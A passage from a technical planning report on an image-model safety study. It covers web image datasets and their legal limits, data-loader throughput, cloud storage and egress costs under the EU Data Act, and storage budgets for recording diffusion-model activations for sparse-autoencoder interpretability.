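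### Copyright, website terms and privacy

Ordinary pictures carry legal risks too. LAION relies on exceptions in EU and German copyright law that allow research organisations to analyse protected works. This is LAION's own reading of the law, and copyright exceptions do not protect against claims under privacy or child-protection law.

Many websites also forbid automated downloading in their terms of service. Lee and colleagues examined the 50 domains that supply the most images to the English part of CommonPool. These domains account for about 45% of the images, and 60% of those images come from sites with such a ban, which is about 27% of the English collection before counting smaller sites. Lee and colleagues say that whoever downloads the images is responsible for complying with the terms.

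Which privacy law applies depends on where the researchers work. Hong and colleagues explain that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to personal data even when it is public, and to organisations of any size, though it relaxes some duties for scientific research. California's law mainly covers large businesses and would probably not apply to a university. Hong and colleagues stored the images they downloaded on a secure server.

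### Datasets that come with their images

A few collections avoid link rot by distributing the images themselves. They can do this because the images are in the public domain or their owners have allowed sharing.

| Dataset | What researchers receive | Size | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | Links and captions | 12.8 billion pairs | Open licence for the table only |
| Re-LAION-5B | Links and captions | 5.5 billion pairs | Open licence for the table only |
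| CommonCatalog | Images and machine-written captions | About 70 million | Creative Commons licences for the images |
| Public Domain 12M | Images and machine-written captions | About 12 million | Public domain |

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) presents CommonCatalog as a way to make research on image generators reproducible, and describes this as impossible with LAION-5B. The curators of Public Domain 12M keep their own copies of the images. If they have to remove one, they replace it with a similar image from a reserve of about 25 million (*Public Domain 12M*, 2024). They argue that distributing datasets as lists of links shifts the cost of every download onto the original websites, which often belong to public institutions.

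Video datasets are at an earlier stage. LAION's *Projects* page lists LAION-BVD, with 1.3 billion video URLs and 80 million downloaded videos. But LAION's *FAQ* says its datasets contain no original media, so outsiders will probably have to download the videos themselves.

The two hosted image collections in the table together hold roughly 80 million pictures, about four-fifths of what the example project needs. But they are a poor test of filtering. Their curators chose pictures by licence and, for Public Domain 12M, also by appearance, so there may be little harmful material to filter out. The machine-written captions also lack the names, slurs and other personal or offensive text that people attach to pictures online.

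For part (c), the group would do better to use Re-LAION-5B and check every file against its hash. If LAION's links have aged like those in Conceptual Captions, about a third still lead to the original file, so the group would have to try roughly 300 million links. This would take one machine about two and a half days at the speed given for img2dataset. However, the group's "unfiltered" version would already lack the pairs that LAION removed, so the experiment could measure only what a second filter adds.

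## Feeding images to the GPUs

The data loader is the software that turns stored image files into batches in GPU memory. It prepares the next few batches while the GPUs process the current one. If it falls behind, the GPUs sit idle, which engineers call a data stall.

### The stages of a data loader

A typical loader works in five stages, each with its own limit:

1. Fetching files from remote storage depends on network bandwidth and on the delay before each reply. Some storage services also cap the number of requests per second.
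2. Decoding takes most of the preparation time for images, and the number of processor cores limits it.
3. Resizing also uses processor cores. So does augmentation, meaning random crops, mirroring or colour changes that give the model more variety.
4. Batching means copying the pictures into one continuous block of memory. The limit here is the speed of memory, and careless code copies the same picture several times.
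5. Copying the batch to the GPU depends on the link between the two memories. This is rarely a problem for small images. At 1,450 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels per second, the link carries about 220 MB per second, less than 1% of what it can realistically handle.

Most loaders use Python, and its standard version has a global lock that lets only one thread (a line of work within a program) run Python code at a time. Loaders usually get around this by starting several separate copies of Python, called workers, which pass finished batches to the main program. PyTorch, a widely used training library, works this way.

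Hira, Puhrsch and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Performant Data Loading*, measured the workaround's overhead on a 96-core machine using ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs. PyTorch's loader seemed to spend more than half of its processor time passing data between workers. It took 59 seconds to deliver the first batch with four workers and 277 seconds with 32, because every worker received its own copy of the list of file names. Programmers can avoid that copying, and would need to for part (c), because a list of separate files there would be almost 80 times as long.

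Hira and colleagues' loader, SPDL, runs in a single Python process. One thread schedules the fetching and decoding, and other threads do that work with code that releases the lock while it runs. SPDL peaked at 2,627 images per second, compared with 1,510 for PyTorch, and used 38% less CPU time on average. A version of Python without the lock raised SPDL's peak to 3,158. However, the test used only one of the machine's eight GPUs. With all eight running, each would have only 12 CPU cores.

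### How fast the images have to arrive

The slowest stage sets the pace, and for most image training that is either the network or the processor:

network limit = bandwidth ÷ bytes per image

processor limit = number of cores × images each core prepares per second

The GPUs wait whenever they can consume more images per second than the lower of these two limits.

Versaci and Busonera (2025), in *Hiding Latencies in Network-Based Image Loading for Deep Learning*, measured how quickly GPUs consume images when training ResNet-50, a small, fast, older image classifier. One Nvidia A100 consumed about 1,450 images per second, and eight consumed 11,200. The example project's small encoder does roughly as much arithmetic per image, so these rates are a reasonable estimate for it, though they could be off by a factor of two.

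At 30 KB per picture, eight GPUs would need about 336 MB per second. A one-gigabit network connection carries at most 125 MB:

125 MB ÷ 30 KB ≈ 4,170 images per second

The GPUs would then be busy only 37% of the time, so one pass through the 100 million pictures would take 6.7 hours instead of 2.5 and use 53 GPU-hours instead of 20. A ten-gigabit connection would remove this limit. File size matters just as much as connection speed. ImageNet's files average 115 KB, which is too large for a one-gigabit connection to keep even one of these GPUs busy.

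The processor may also be too slow. If SPDL reached its peak with 32 workers, the most that Hira and colleagues list, each worker prepared about 82 images per second. At that rate, 96 cores would deliver about 7,900 images per second, short of 11,200. The project's images are smaller than ImageNet's and should decode faster, so 96 cores might be enough, but the group would have to measure this.

Part (b), which fine-tunes the 12-billion-parameter model, makes far lower demands. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 tokens:

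6 × 12 billion × 4,096 ≈ 295 trillion operations

An A100 running well performs perhaps 150 trillion floating-point operations per second, so each image takes about two seconds. This rough estimate leaves out the extra time for activation recomputation.

| | Small encoder | 12-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Images eight GPUs consume per second | About 11,200 | About 4 |
| Assumed size of each file | 30 KB | 500 KB |
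| Network traffic | 336 MB per second | 2 MB per second |
| Share of a one-gigabit connection | 270% | Less than 2% |

Even if each larger picture took ten times as long to decode as an ImageNet picture, one core could prepare about eight per second, twice as many as the GPUs need. A group that only fine-tunes large image generators can therefore use an ordinary loader and a modest network.

Older measurements show the same pattern. *Analyzing and Mitigating Data Stalls in DNN Training* (2020) kept the data in main memory, so that only preparing the images could cause delays. ResNet-50 needed three or four processor cores for each Nvidia V100 GPU, while lighter models needed 12 to 24. Nvidia's DGX-2, a machine built for AI, had only three per GPU. Newer GPUs process images faster, so the same model now needs more cores per GPU.

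### When storage is far away

A fast connection doesn't help much if the loader waits for each picture to arrive before requesting the next. If each reply takes 20 milliseconds, the loader can fetch at most 50 pictures per second this way. To supply 11,200 per second, it would need at least 224 requests in progress at once, or at least 1,680 if each reply took 150 milliseconds.

Versaci and Busonera tested this by training on eight GPUs in Oregon with the images stored in Oregon, Northern California or Stockholm. They compared their own loader with MosaicML Streaming, an existing tool.

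| Location of the images | Reply time | MosaicML Streaming | Versaci and Busonera's loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Under 1 ms | 6,209 images per second | 10,608 |
| Northern California | About 20 ms | 5,424 | 10,587 |
| Stockholm | About 150 ms | 3,992 | 10,485 |

With no data loading, GPU throughput was 11,199. MosaicML Streaming therefore left the GPUs idle nearly half the time, even when the images were stored nearby.

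The loader keeps many requests open at once and fills each batch with whichever images arrive first. If it waited for particular images, a single slow connection could hold up a batch for several seconds. Training already uses the images in random order, so this extra shuffling should do no harm, but it makes a run harder to repeat with exactly the same batches.

Something other than the network, perhaps decoding, probably explains part of the gap. In a separate test without decoding, one copy of MosaicML Streaming read 326 MB per second from the nearby server. Training used eight copies, which together could in principle have read about twice the 1.3 GB per second that the GPUs needed. Versaci and Busonera's loader decodes images on the GPU, which may account for part of its advantage.

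### Video and batches of uneven size

Video is harder because preparation times vary widely. Most formats store many frames as changes from other frames, so a loader that needs 16 frames may have to decode hundreds. Suppose a core decodes 300 frames per second. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second takes one second, and a one-minute clip takes six. If each training step lasts two seconds, the one-minute clip arrives late unless the loader started on it at least three steps earlier, even if there are enough cores to keep up on average.

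One late batch delays every GPU, because they combine their gradients at the end of each step. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DATAHELIX*, recorded a step in which one processor waited 61 seconds for data while another spent 60 seconds waiting for the rest to catch up. Their goal is for the next batch to be ready before the current step ends:

preparation time + delivery time ≤ GPU time for the current batch

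The DataHelix system predicts how long each clip will take to decode from its length and resolution, then assigns it to a group of processor cores. It does this before decoding because decoded clips are much larger, and moving them to another machine can take more time than it saves. Sixty-four frames of 448 by 448 pixels take up 39 MB, or 154 MB once the loader converts them to 32-bit numbers.

Across 11 video and multimodal workloads on eight Ascend 910B processors, DataHelix processed 2.72 times as many samples per second as ordinary loaders. It was 1.82 times as fast as Ray, a general tool for spreading work across processors. The comparison with Ray is fairer because both systems had 96 cores. On four servers with two A100s each, which is closer to what a university might have, DataHelix was only 1.36 times as fast as ordinary loaders.

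Adding more workers did not always help. When Li and colleagues increased the number of additional worker groups from 16 to 24, the median speedup over ordinary loaders fell from 2.53x to 2.10x, and one workload ran slower than it did with an ordinary loader. They attribute this to workers competing for shared resources.

Samples of uneven size also slow training after they are loaded. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models trained on text, images, video, sound and robot actions, in which a video often has more than 100 times as many tokens as an image. If one GPU receives a video and another an image, the GPU with the image finishes early and waits for the other.

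NVIDIA's loader fills each GPU's batch up to a fixed number of tokens rather than samples. It also makes all GPUs draw data of the same type and resolution at each step, which raised training throughput by 54%. When the next sample is too big for the space left in a batch, the loader sets it aside, looks for a smaller one, and starts the next batch with the larger one. This added another 8%. The gains would probably be smaller on a few GPUs, where one is less likely to fall behind.

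The example project avoids the problem by using one picture size in each part. A video project could likewise give every clip the same length and resolution, but trimming the clips might remove the few harmful seconds that a safety study needs.

### Telling a data stall from a slow model

The quickest way to test whether the data loader is slowing training is to replace it with one that returns the same made-up batch every time. If training speeds up a lot, the loader was the problem. If the speed barely changes, the model is the limit, and a better loader won't help. Hira and colleagues used this test to show that SPDL could feed a vision transformer at close to its maximum speed.

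A method called DS-Analyzer, which *Analysis of Distributed Deep Learning in the Cloud* (2022) describes, also shows which stage is slow. The researcher times the same amount of training three times:

- with made-up data already on the GPU
- with real data, after clearing any copies from main memory
- with real data held entirely in main memory

Suppose these runs take 100, 220 and 130 seconds. Decoding and other preparation add 30 seconds, the difference between the first and last runs, and fetching adds 90 seconds, the difference between the second and last. More processor cores would therefore save at most 30 seconds. The full dataset in part (c) would not fit in most machines' memory, but a sample of a million pictures takes up only about 30 GB.

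During a long run, it helps to record how many finished batches are waiting in the loader's queue. A full queue means the model is slower than the loader, and an empty one means the GPUs are about to wait for data. NVIDIA logs the queue size for each type of data, along with waiting times. With several GPUs, the researcher needs a separate record for each, because a data stall on one shows up on the others as time spent waiting to combine gradients.

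Another sign is that changing the model or batch size doesn't save time when it should. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Data Stalls in DNN Training*, larger batches reduced GPU computing time, but a full pass through the data took just as long because the CPU could not prepare images any faster.

### Packing and caching

Packing pictures into shards reduces the number of file requests. Eight GPUs at full speed require 11,200 requests per second if each picture is a separate file, but only about one per second if each shard holds 10,000 pictures. The download tool img2dataset already writes shards, so the group needs no extra work to create them.

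However, a program that reads shards from start to finish cannot pick pictures in a completely random order. Loaders usually shuffle the order of the shards and then mix the pictures within a window held in memory. Versaci and Busonera point out that pictures stored close together still end up in nearby batches. This could matter for CLIP-style training, which relies on comparisons within each batch. The group can reduce the problem by shuffling the list of links before downloading anything.

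Shards also make a dataset harder to change. For the filtered version in part (c), the group could write a second set of shards, which would take up to 3 TB more, or keep one set and give the loader a list of pictures to skip. Skipping is simpler and ensures both versions use identical files, but the loader still has to read the pictures it skips.

*FFSlim* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a format that packs a dataset into one large file but still allows samples to be read in fully random order. It stores each picture once, together with all its captions, so a picture already in memory can be used for several training examples. On MSCOCO, which has 118,000 photographs with about five captions each, it loaded 542 samples per second. The rate fell to 256 without the caching, and to 108 without the packing as well.

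Part (c) has only one caption per picture, so it would gain from the packing but not from this kind of caching. Yang and colleagues left shard formats such as WebDataset out of their comparison because those formats do not allow full shuffling, so their results don't show whether the group would gain anything by converting its shards.

FFSlim loaded data 2.07 times as fast as the best alternative on average, but training time on seven models fell by only 5% to 14%. Loading had presumably held up the GPUs for only a small part of the time.

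The simplest solution is often to cache the group's 3 TB of shards on a fast disk inside the machine, so that only the first pass depends on the network. Caching in main memory helps less unless it can hold most of the dataset, because each picture is used only once per pass and newer pictures may replace it before it is needed again. If the group has to delete a picture, for example after finding that it is illegal, it also has to delete it from every extra copy.

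### Decoding on the GPU and preparing data in advance

Nvidia's DALI software can move image decoding and resizing from the processor to the GPU. This helps when a machine has few processor cores, but it uses GPU time and memory that training also needs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Data Stalls in DNN Training* reports that DALI removed preparation delays on a slower GPU paired with three processor cores, but left a V100 stalled 50% of the time. Different decoders can produce slightly different pixels, so the group should use the same one for the filtered and unfiltered versions.

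Some groups prepare their images once and save the result. For *LoC-Path*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about microscope slides, which often measure more than 10,000 pixels on each side. They had already used an image encoder to turn small pieces of each slide into lists of numbers, but reading these lists still slowed training more than the GPUs' arithmetic did.

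Hu and colleagues switched to a simpler file format that programs can read with less overhead, stored each number in 16 bits, and loaded several slides per batch instead of one. One training stage went from more than a day to under 20 hours on six GPUs, which saves at least 24 GPU-hours, and other stages ran two to three times as fast. They made the changes together, so it is unclear how much the file format contributed. They note that the old formats were not a problem on one or two GPUs.

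For a diffusion model, the equivalent is to run the autoencoder once on each picture and store the compressed results, known as latents. Training can then skip decoding the image files, resizing them and running the autoencoder. For Flux 1, the latents of a 1,024 by 1,024 picture take about 0.5 MB at 16 bits, roughly as much as a JPEG, so storing latents saves computation but not disk space.

Stored latents also fix the crop, colours and resolution of every picture. If researchers later want different augmentation, or want to test whether small changes to the pixels can get around a safety measure, they have to go back to the original images and run the autoencoder again. NVIDIA kept these choices open for Cosmos 3 by computing latents during training, but the autoencoder took up most of the forward pass in the smaller models until NVIDIA made it faster.

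Storing latents would help little in part (b), because the autoencoder needs very little computation compared with the 12-billion-parameter network. In part (c), the group cannot store the encoder's output in advance because the encoder is the model being trained. The small copies that img2dataset saves already remove the need for most of the resizing. They are large enough for some random cropping, but the group would have to download the images again to train a higher-resolution encoder.

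## The cost of storing and moving data

The 100 million images in part (c) take up about 4 terabytes (TB) and cost less than $100 a month to store in the cloud. Data becomes a serious expense when a collection contains billions of images, or when a group has to move it repeatedly between providers.

### Four charges

Cloud providers generally charge for data in four ways:

- Volume: a monthly rate for each gigabyte stored.
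- Requests: a tiny fee each time a program writes, reads or lists a file, whatever the file's size.
- Egress: a fee for each gigabyte that leaves the provider's network. Uploading is usually free.
- Fast storage: a higher monthly rate for space that GPU machines can read quickly.

In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* listed ordinary storage in one region at about $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Moving data out of the cloud, known as egress, cost $0.12 per gigabyte for the first 10 TB each month, falling to $0.08 above 150 TB. In October 2026, AWS's price page, *Amazon S3*, used an egress price of $0.09 per gigabyte in an example for Ireland. For storage on AWS, Toor, the marketing chief of the storage company Cloudian, gives a price of $0.023 per gigabyte per month for the first and most expensive tier. Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists storage at $0.015 per gigabyte per month, with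 no egress fee.

The table applies these prices to the example project and to the 240 TB that a LAION member recalled for the full LAION-5B download.

| Provider | Keeping 4 TB for a month | Taking out one copy of 4 TB | Keeping 240 TB for a month | Taking out one copy of 240 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $75 | $450 | $4,470 | $22,600 |
| AWS | $86 | $330 | About $5,000 | Up to $20,100 |
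| Cloudflare | $60 | $0 | $3,600 | $0 |

The highest AWS figure assumes $0.09 for every gigabyte, although AWS lowers the rate for large volumes. Prices also vary by region.

A three-person group can afford any of the costs listed for 4 TB. Storing the larger collection on Google Cloud would cost about $54,000 a year, and transferring a single copy out would cost as much as five months of storage.

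Providers also offer cheaper storage for data that customers rarely read. Google Cloud's "nearline" class costs half as much as ordinary storage, but reading the data back costs $0.01 per gigabyte, which equals the monthly saving. Nearline therefore saves money only if the group reads the whole collection less than once a month. The "archive" class would hold 240 TB for about $270 a month, with a minimum charge of one year. Reading it all back would cost about $11,200, before any egress fee.

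Archive storage suits a finished project better than an active one. For about $54 a year, the group could keep the exact 4 TB of images behind a published result, so it could still check the result later if the original image links stopped working.

### Millions of small files

Google Cloud charges $0.005 per 1,000 writes and $0.0004 per 1,000 reads. If the group stores every image as a separate file, the request charges are:

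100 million ÷ 1,000 × $0.005 = $500 to upload

100 million ÷ 1,000 × $0.0004 = $40 for each pass through the data

With 10,000 images per shard, the dataset has only 10,000 files. Uploading them costs about five cents, and reading them costs less than one cent per pass.

Request fees can make a project with a web-scale collection unaffordable if each image is stored as a separate file. Uploading 5.85 billion images separately would cost about $29,000, more than storing them for six months. Packing them into shards would cut the upload cost to about $3. Cloudflare doesn't charge for egress, but it does charge for requests. At its prices, 100 million separate files would cost about $450 to upload and $36 to read once.

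Small files can also increase the amount of storage a group pays for. AWS bills each file in its infrequent-access classes as at least 128 KB. It would therefore bill an average image of 41 KB at about three times its real size, and the project's 4 TB as about 13 TB. Two of the archive classes add 40 KB of billable metadata to each file, which would almost double the original 4 TB.

If the group keeps an index of where each picture starts and ends in a shard, a program can request a single picture without reading the whole shard. Google Cloud charges egress and retrieval fees on the data a program reads, so an auditor who wants one picture doesn't have to pay for the rest of the shard.

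### How long a transfer takes

Network speeds are in bits and file sizes are in bytes, so the calculation needs a factor of eight:

transfer time = bytes × 8 ÷ bits per second

| Amount of data | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 TB | 8.9 hours | 53 minutes |
| 240 TB | 22 days | 2.2 days |

These are best cases, since other people often share the connection and the storage at either end may be slower than the network.

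Waiting for the data can cost more than transferring it. If the group rents an eight-GPU machine and leaves it idle for the 8.9 hours the images take to arrive, it pays for 71 unused GPU-hours. One pass through the 100 million images takes the same machine only about 20 GPU-hours at its full speed of about 11,200 images per second. The group can avoid most of this cost by copying the data to a separate rented disk before starting the GPUs, or by training on the first shards while the rest arrive.

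### When the data and the GPUs are in different places

Neither AWS nor Google Cloud charges for moving data from storage to its own machines in the same region. Small groups often cannot take advantage of this. The GPUs they can afford may belong to another provider, or a university may have given them time on its own cluster. They then pay an egress fee each time they copy the data out.

Moving data between regions can cost money even within one provider. Google Cloud charges $0.02 per gigabyte between regions in North America and $0.05 from North America to Europe. Moving 4 TB would cost about $75 within North America or $186 to Europe.

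A group with data and GPUs in different places can copy everything to a disk near the GPUs before training, which engineers call staging. It can also stream the images over the network as training needs them, or keep them with a provider that has no egress fee. Suppose the group trains for ten passes on each version of the dataset, 20 passes in all, within one month:

| Arrangement | Storage for the month | Moving the data | Main drawback |
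|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud storage and GPUs in the same region | $75 | $0 | The group has to use Google's GPUs |
| Google Cloud storage, staged elsewhere | $75 | $450 | Needs 4 TB of disk near the GPUs |
| Google Cloud storage, streamed elsewhere | $75 | $8,300 | Incurs the egress fee on every pass |
| Cloudflare storage, staged or streamed | $60 | $0 | Speed depends on the connection |

Repeatedly streaming data from a large cloud is by far the most expensive choice. It is an easy mistake to make because the training program works normally and the charge appears only on the bill. If the loader saves each shard to disk during the first pass, the group pays to transfer the data only once.

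Streaming from Cloudflare costs nothing extra, but a one-gigabit connection would leave eight GPUs idle most of the time. The best arrangement for part (c) is probably storage with no egress fee, plus a local copy that the loader builds during the first pass.

Storing the images on Cloudflare from the start avoids the cost of moving them there later. Cloudflare warns that a customer's old provider may charge for transferring data to its service. If a group downloads the images by running img2dataset on an AWS machine and saves the shards to Cloudflare, every shard leaves Amazon's network and counts as egress. Running the program on a university computer avoids this.

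### Fast storage near the GPUs

A staged copy needs a disk fast enough to keep up with training. Google Cloud sells fast object storage for about $0.11 per gigabyte per month, more than five times its ordinary rate. Storing 4 TB there would cost about $410 a month, but Google bills by the hour, so storing it for three days would cost about $40, plus $12 to write the data and $2 for each pass over it. The group can keep its main copy in ordinary storage and rent the fast space only during training.

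The same approach doesn't work well for 240 TB. A month of fast storage would cost about $24,600, so a group with that much data would normally have to stream it or work on a sample.

AWS takes a different approach with S3 Files, which lets programs use object storage as if it were an ordinary disk. By default it copies only small files to fast storage, which AWS prices at $0.30 per gigabyte per month. It reads large files directly from object storage, and AWS charges only for the requests. If the project's images were separate files, a full pass would copy nearly all of them to fast storage, at more than $1,100 a month, whereas images packed into shards would stay in object storage.

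### Waivers and the EU Data Act

AWS waives its usual transfer fees for the first 100 GB a month sent to the internet, all uploads from the internet, and transfers within a region, among other cases. None of the exemptions it lists is specifically for research. A university may have negotiated its own discount, so a research group may want to ask its computing department before budgeting for the full price.

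The EU Data Act limits what cloud providers can charge customers in the EU who leave. Its main rules have applied since 12 September 2025 (cloudmagazin, 2026). Until 11 January 2027, providers may charge only the costs directly linked to the switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching at all, according to *switching charge*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

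The Act's definition of switching charges, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes egress fees and covers moves to the customer's own computers as well as to another provider. Providers may still charge a penalty for ending a contract early.

Despite the ban, a customer who uses two providers side by side may still have to pay egress fees. Computer Weekly's description of it as a ban on charging "data egress or switching fees" is therefore too broad. Article 34 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, allows a provider to pass on its own egress costs in that case, but no more. Recital 99, an explanatory passage that the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, says providers may continue to do so after the ban on switching charges takes effect.

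A European group that moves its whole collection out of AWS for good in February 2027 should therefore pay no egress fee. If it keeps the collection in AWS and sends a copy to a cheaper GPU provider, AWS can still charge what the transfer costs it. The Act may not cover a copy sent to a collaborator or a university server, because the group is neither leaving AWS nor using a second cloud service.

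Techzine's *EU Data Act in force as of today* reports that the large providers have responded differently to the rule on parallel use. Google dropped its fees for these transfers in the EU and the UK, Microsoft began charging at cost, and AWS offered lower rates on request. TechRound reports that Google's offer covered 21 services for customers on premium plans, so a small group would need both its storage service and its plan to qualify. On AWS, the group has to contact customer support, and the reduced rate applies only to "eligible use cases".

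The rules may still change. The European Commission's *Digital package* describes a proposal, the Digital Omnibus, that would exempt some smaller providers and custom-made services from the switching rules. But the exemptions would not cover basic infrastructure services, which normally include rented storage, and the ban on switching charges would still apply to exempted custom-made services, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* reports that EU governments were still negotiating the text in July 2026.

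### Buying disks instead

A group that buys its own disks pays no monthly or egress fees. Three years of cloud storage for 4 TB costs about $2,700 at Google Cloud's prices and $2,160 at Cloudflare's, which the group can compare with the price of two disks, one of them a backup. For 240 TB, the cloud totals are about $161,000 and $130,000, but a group storing that much itself would also have to pay for servers, electricity and someone to replace failed disks.

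Changes in the price of memory and flash chips (used in fast disks) affect these options at different times. A university pays the current price whenever it buys equipment, so a quote from the start of a grant application may be out of date by the time the money arrives. Cloud customers pay more only when the provider raises its rates. As of June 2026, the latest price update Google Cloud listed for its storage service was from April 2023, so its list prices did not yet reflect any increase in hardware costs since then.

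Network charges can rise separately. Akave's *Google Cloud Is Doubling Its Peering Egress Rates on May 1* reports an increase for data that leaves through peering, a direct link between Google's network and another one. Akave sells competing storage, so it has an interest in making egress fees look bad. The increase does not affect the ordinary internet rates in the calculations above, but a university that receives data through a peering link should check which rate it pays.

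## Recording a model's internal activations

The 100 million images in part (c) of the example project take up about 4 TB. Part (a) involves only 50,000 images, but the activations that the model computes while generating them could take up about 900 times as much space.

Researchers record activations to study how a generator produces a picture. Activations can show where in the model a harmful idea appears, and whether changing the numbers there prevents the harmful picture. *One-Step is Enough*, a 2024 paper on interpreting image generators, says that "activations" in this kind of model can mean the residual stream (a running total that each layer reads and adds to), the amount that a single layer adds, or the output of individual neurons inside a layer. Most of the studies below record the residual stream. A layer often has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers,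 so recording neurons would take about four times the storage space.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in an activation rarely has a clear meaning, because models represent more concepts than they have numbers to store them in. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. For an activation *x*, it works like this:

1. The encoder multiplies *x* by a grid of weights, which gives a score for every feature on the list.
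2. It keeps the highest scores, for example the top 64, and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a list of numbers as long as *x*, and adds up the results.
4. Training compares this sum with *x* and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference.

In symbols, with *E* and *D* for the weights of the encoder and decoder and *b* for a learned offset:

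features: z = top-k(E(x − b))

reconstruction: x̂ = Dz + b

error: ‖x − x̂‖²

Some versions penalise nonzero scores instead of fixing their number. Xu and colleagues trained autoencoders that turn 1,152 numbers into 18,432 features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the image patches that give it the highest scores. They test whether it affects the picture by adding its direction to the activations during generation.

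Training an autoencoder often takes several attempts. When Shabalin and colleagues used the standard method on Flux 1, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they were almost never active. A few dozen directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations, and the autoencoder had concentrated on those. Rescaling the activations so that all directions varied equally reduced the dead features to less than 30%. Each new attempt needs the activations again, so many groups save them.

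### How much space activations need

size = images × steps × layers × tokens × width × bytes per number

The width is how many numbers the model holds for each token, which is 3,072 in Flux 1. Each of its 57 blocks counts as one layer here. In 19 of them, text and image tokens have separate weights, and in the other 38 they share the same weights. A block with separate weights has about 36 × 3,072² parameters and a block with shared weights about 15 × 3,072², so the published dimensions can be checked against the size of the model:

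(19 × 36 + 38 × 15) × 3,072² ≈ 11.8 billion parameters

This is close to the published 12 billion. With 50 steps and 16-bit numbers, one picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels needs:

50 × 57 × 4,096 × 3,072 × 2 bytes ≈ 72 GB

The activations for 50,000 pictures total about 3.6 petabytes, which would cost roughly $67,000 a month to keep in ordinary cloud storage. Recording activations for the text tokens as well would increase the total by up to an eighth.

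Writing the data to storage would also be difficult. By the rule of thumb used earlier for training, an A100 takes about 0.7 seconds per step, so about 33 seconds per image. Each GPU would then produce more than 2 GB of activations per second.

Almost nobody needs all of this. The table shows how the total for 50,000 pictures falls as the group keeps less.

| What the group keeps | Total size |
|---|---|
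| All 57 layers, all 50 steps | 3.6 PB |
| One layer, all 50 steps | 63 TB |
| One layer, six steps | 7.5 TB |
| One layer, one step | 1.3 TB |
| One layer, six steps, 256 of the 4,096 tokens | 0.47 TB |

### Storage and GPU time in a Stable Diffusion study

*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* gives an unusually complete account of the resources it used. The researchers generated 52,500 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, about as many as in part (a). They recorded activations from one layer in the middle of the network, where each image has only 64 tokens with a width of 1,280, and kept those from six of the 50 denoising steps.

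| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Generating the images and extracting activations | About 11 GPU-hours |
| Activations at all 50 steps | About 409 GiB |
| Activations at six steps | About 48 GiB |
| Prepared training data for each autoencoder | About 92 GiB |
| Training all the reported autoencoders | About 672 GPU-hours |

A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB. The size formula gives 48 GiB for six steps, which matches the reported figure. For 50 steps it gives 401 GiB, but the reported figure is 409 GiB, which matches 51 steps, probably because the image generator makes one extra pass.

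In this study, training took three and a half days on eight A100s, about 60 times as many GPU-hours as generating the images and extracting the activations. Storage was not scarce, since even the activations from all 50 steps would have fitted on an ordinary disk.

They left out steps mainly to reduce the compute needed for training. Their autoencoder reads all of a token's recorded steps at once, so doubling the number of steps doubles the number of inputs. If the number of features also doubles, the autoencoder has four times as many weights.

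The 672 hours cover every autoencoder in the paper, including comparisons with other designs and sizes. The main one has about 59 million weights and went through 96 million training examples. An A100 could do that much arithmetic in about four minutes at the speed assumed above. Even at a tenth of that speed, most of the 672 hours probably went to training many versions and to overheads such as small batches and reading data. A group with few GPU-hours might therefore save more by planning its comparisons carefully and improving its code than by keeping fewer activations.

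Larger models change this balance. With one layer and six steps, Flux 1 needs almost 150 times as much space as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did here, because its layers are wider and process far more tokens.

### Keeping fewer steps

Neighbouring steps have similar activations, so skipping some of them loses less information than you would expect from the number skipped. The Stable Diffusion researchers measured the loss by replacing each skipped activation with a rescaled copy of the last one kept. The average squared error was about 5% when they kept every fifth step, 14% for every tenth and 41% for every twenty-fifth.

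Skipping steps also makes it harder to tell when something enters a picture. In another test, the researchers changed the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. A simple classifier identified the right step from the autoencoder's features 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It reached 54% when the researchers removed differences in the overall size of the change. A safety researcher could use the same approach to find out when nudity or violence enters a picture, but not with activations from only one step. Recording activations at every tenth step would locate the change only to within about ten steps.

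Some groups avoid the problem by studying one-step generators. Shabalin and colleagues mostly used Flux 1 Schnell, a fast version of Flux, rather than the Dev version, which needs at least 20 steps. It is unclear how well findings from a fast model apply to a slower one. Xu and colleagues trained autoencoders on the one-step generator SANA-Sprint and used them unchanged on SANA, the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was derived. Adding a feature's direction still moved the picture towards the requested change on average, but disturbed the rest of the picture more than in SANA-Sprint.

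### Choosing a layer

Recording one layer instead of 57 saves the most space, but researchers may choose the wrong layer. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful meaning may be faint in the encoded prompt, become attached to parts of the picture in the middle layers, and be mixed with texture and layout in the late layers.

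One method compares activations from safe and harmful versions of the same prompt at several places in the model to estimate where an intervention would be most reliable, and only then trains autoencoders. Changing the activations at the chosen place reduced the share of images that automated detectors rated unsafe from 24.7% to 11.5% on Flux 1 Dev, and from 45.7% to 25.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The detectors can make mistakes, and more than a third of the test prompts for Flux still produced at least one unsafe image in ten attempts.

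The example project could similarly use a small pilot to choose its layers. Recording all 57 layers at six steps for 100 pictures takes about 860 GB. The group could delete these files once it had chosen two or three layers.

### Keeping fewer tokens or shorter activations

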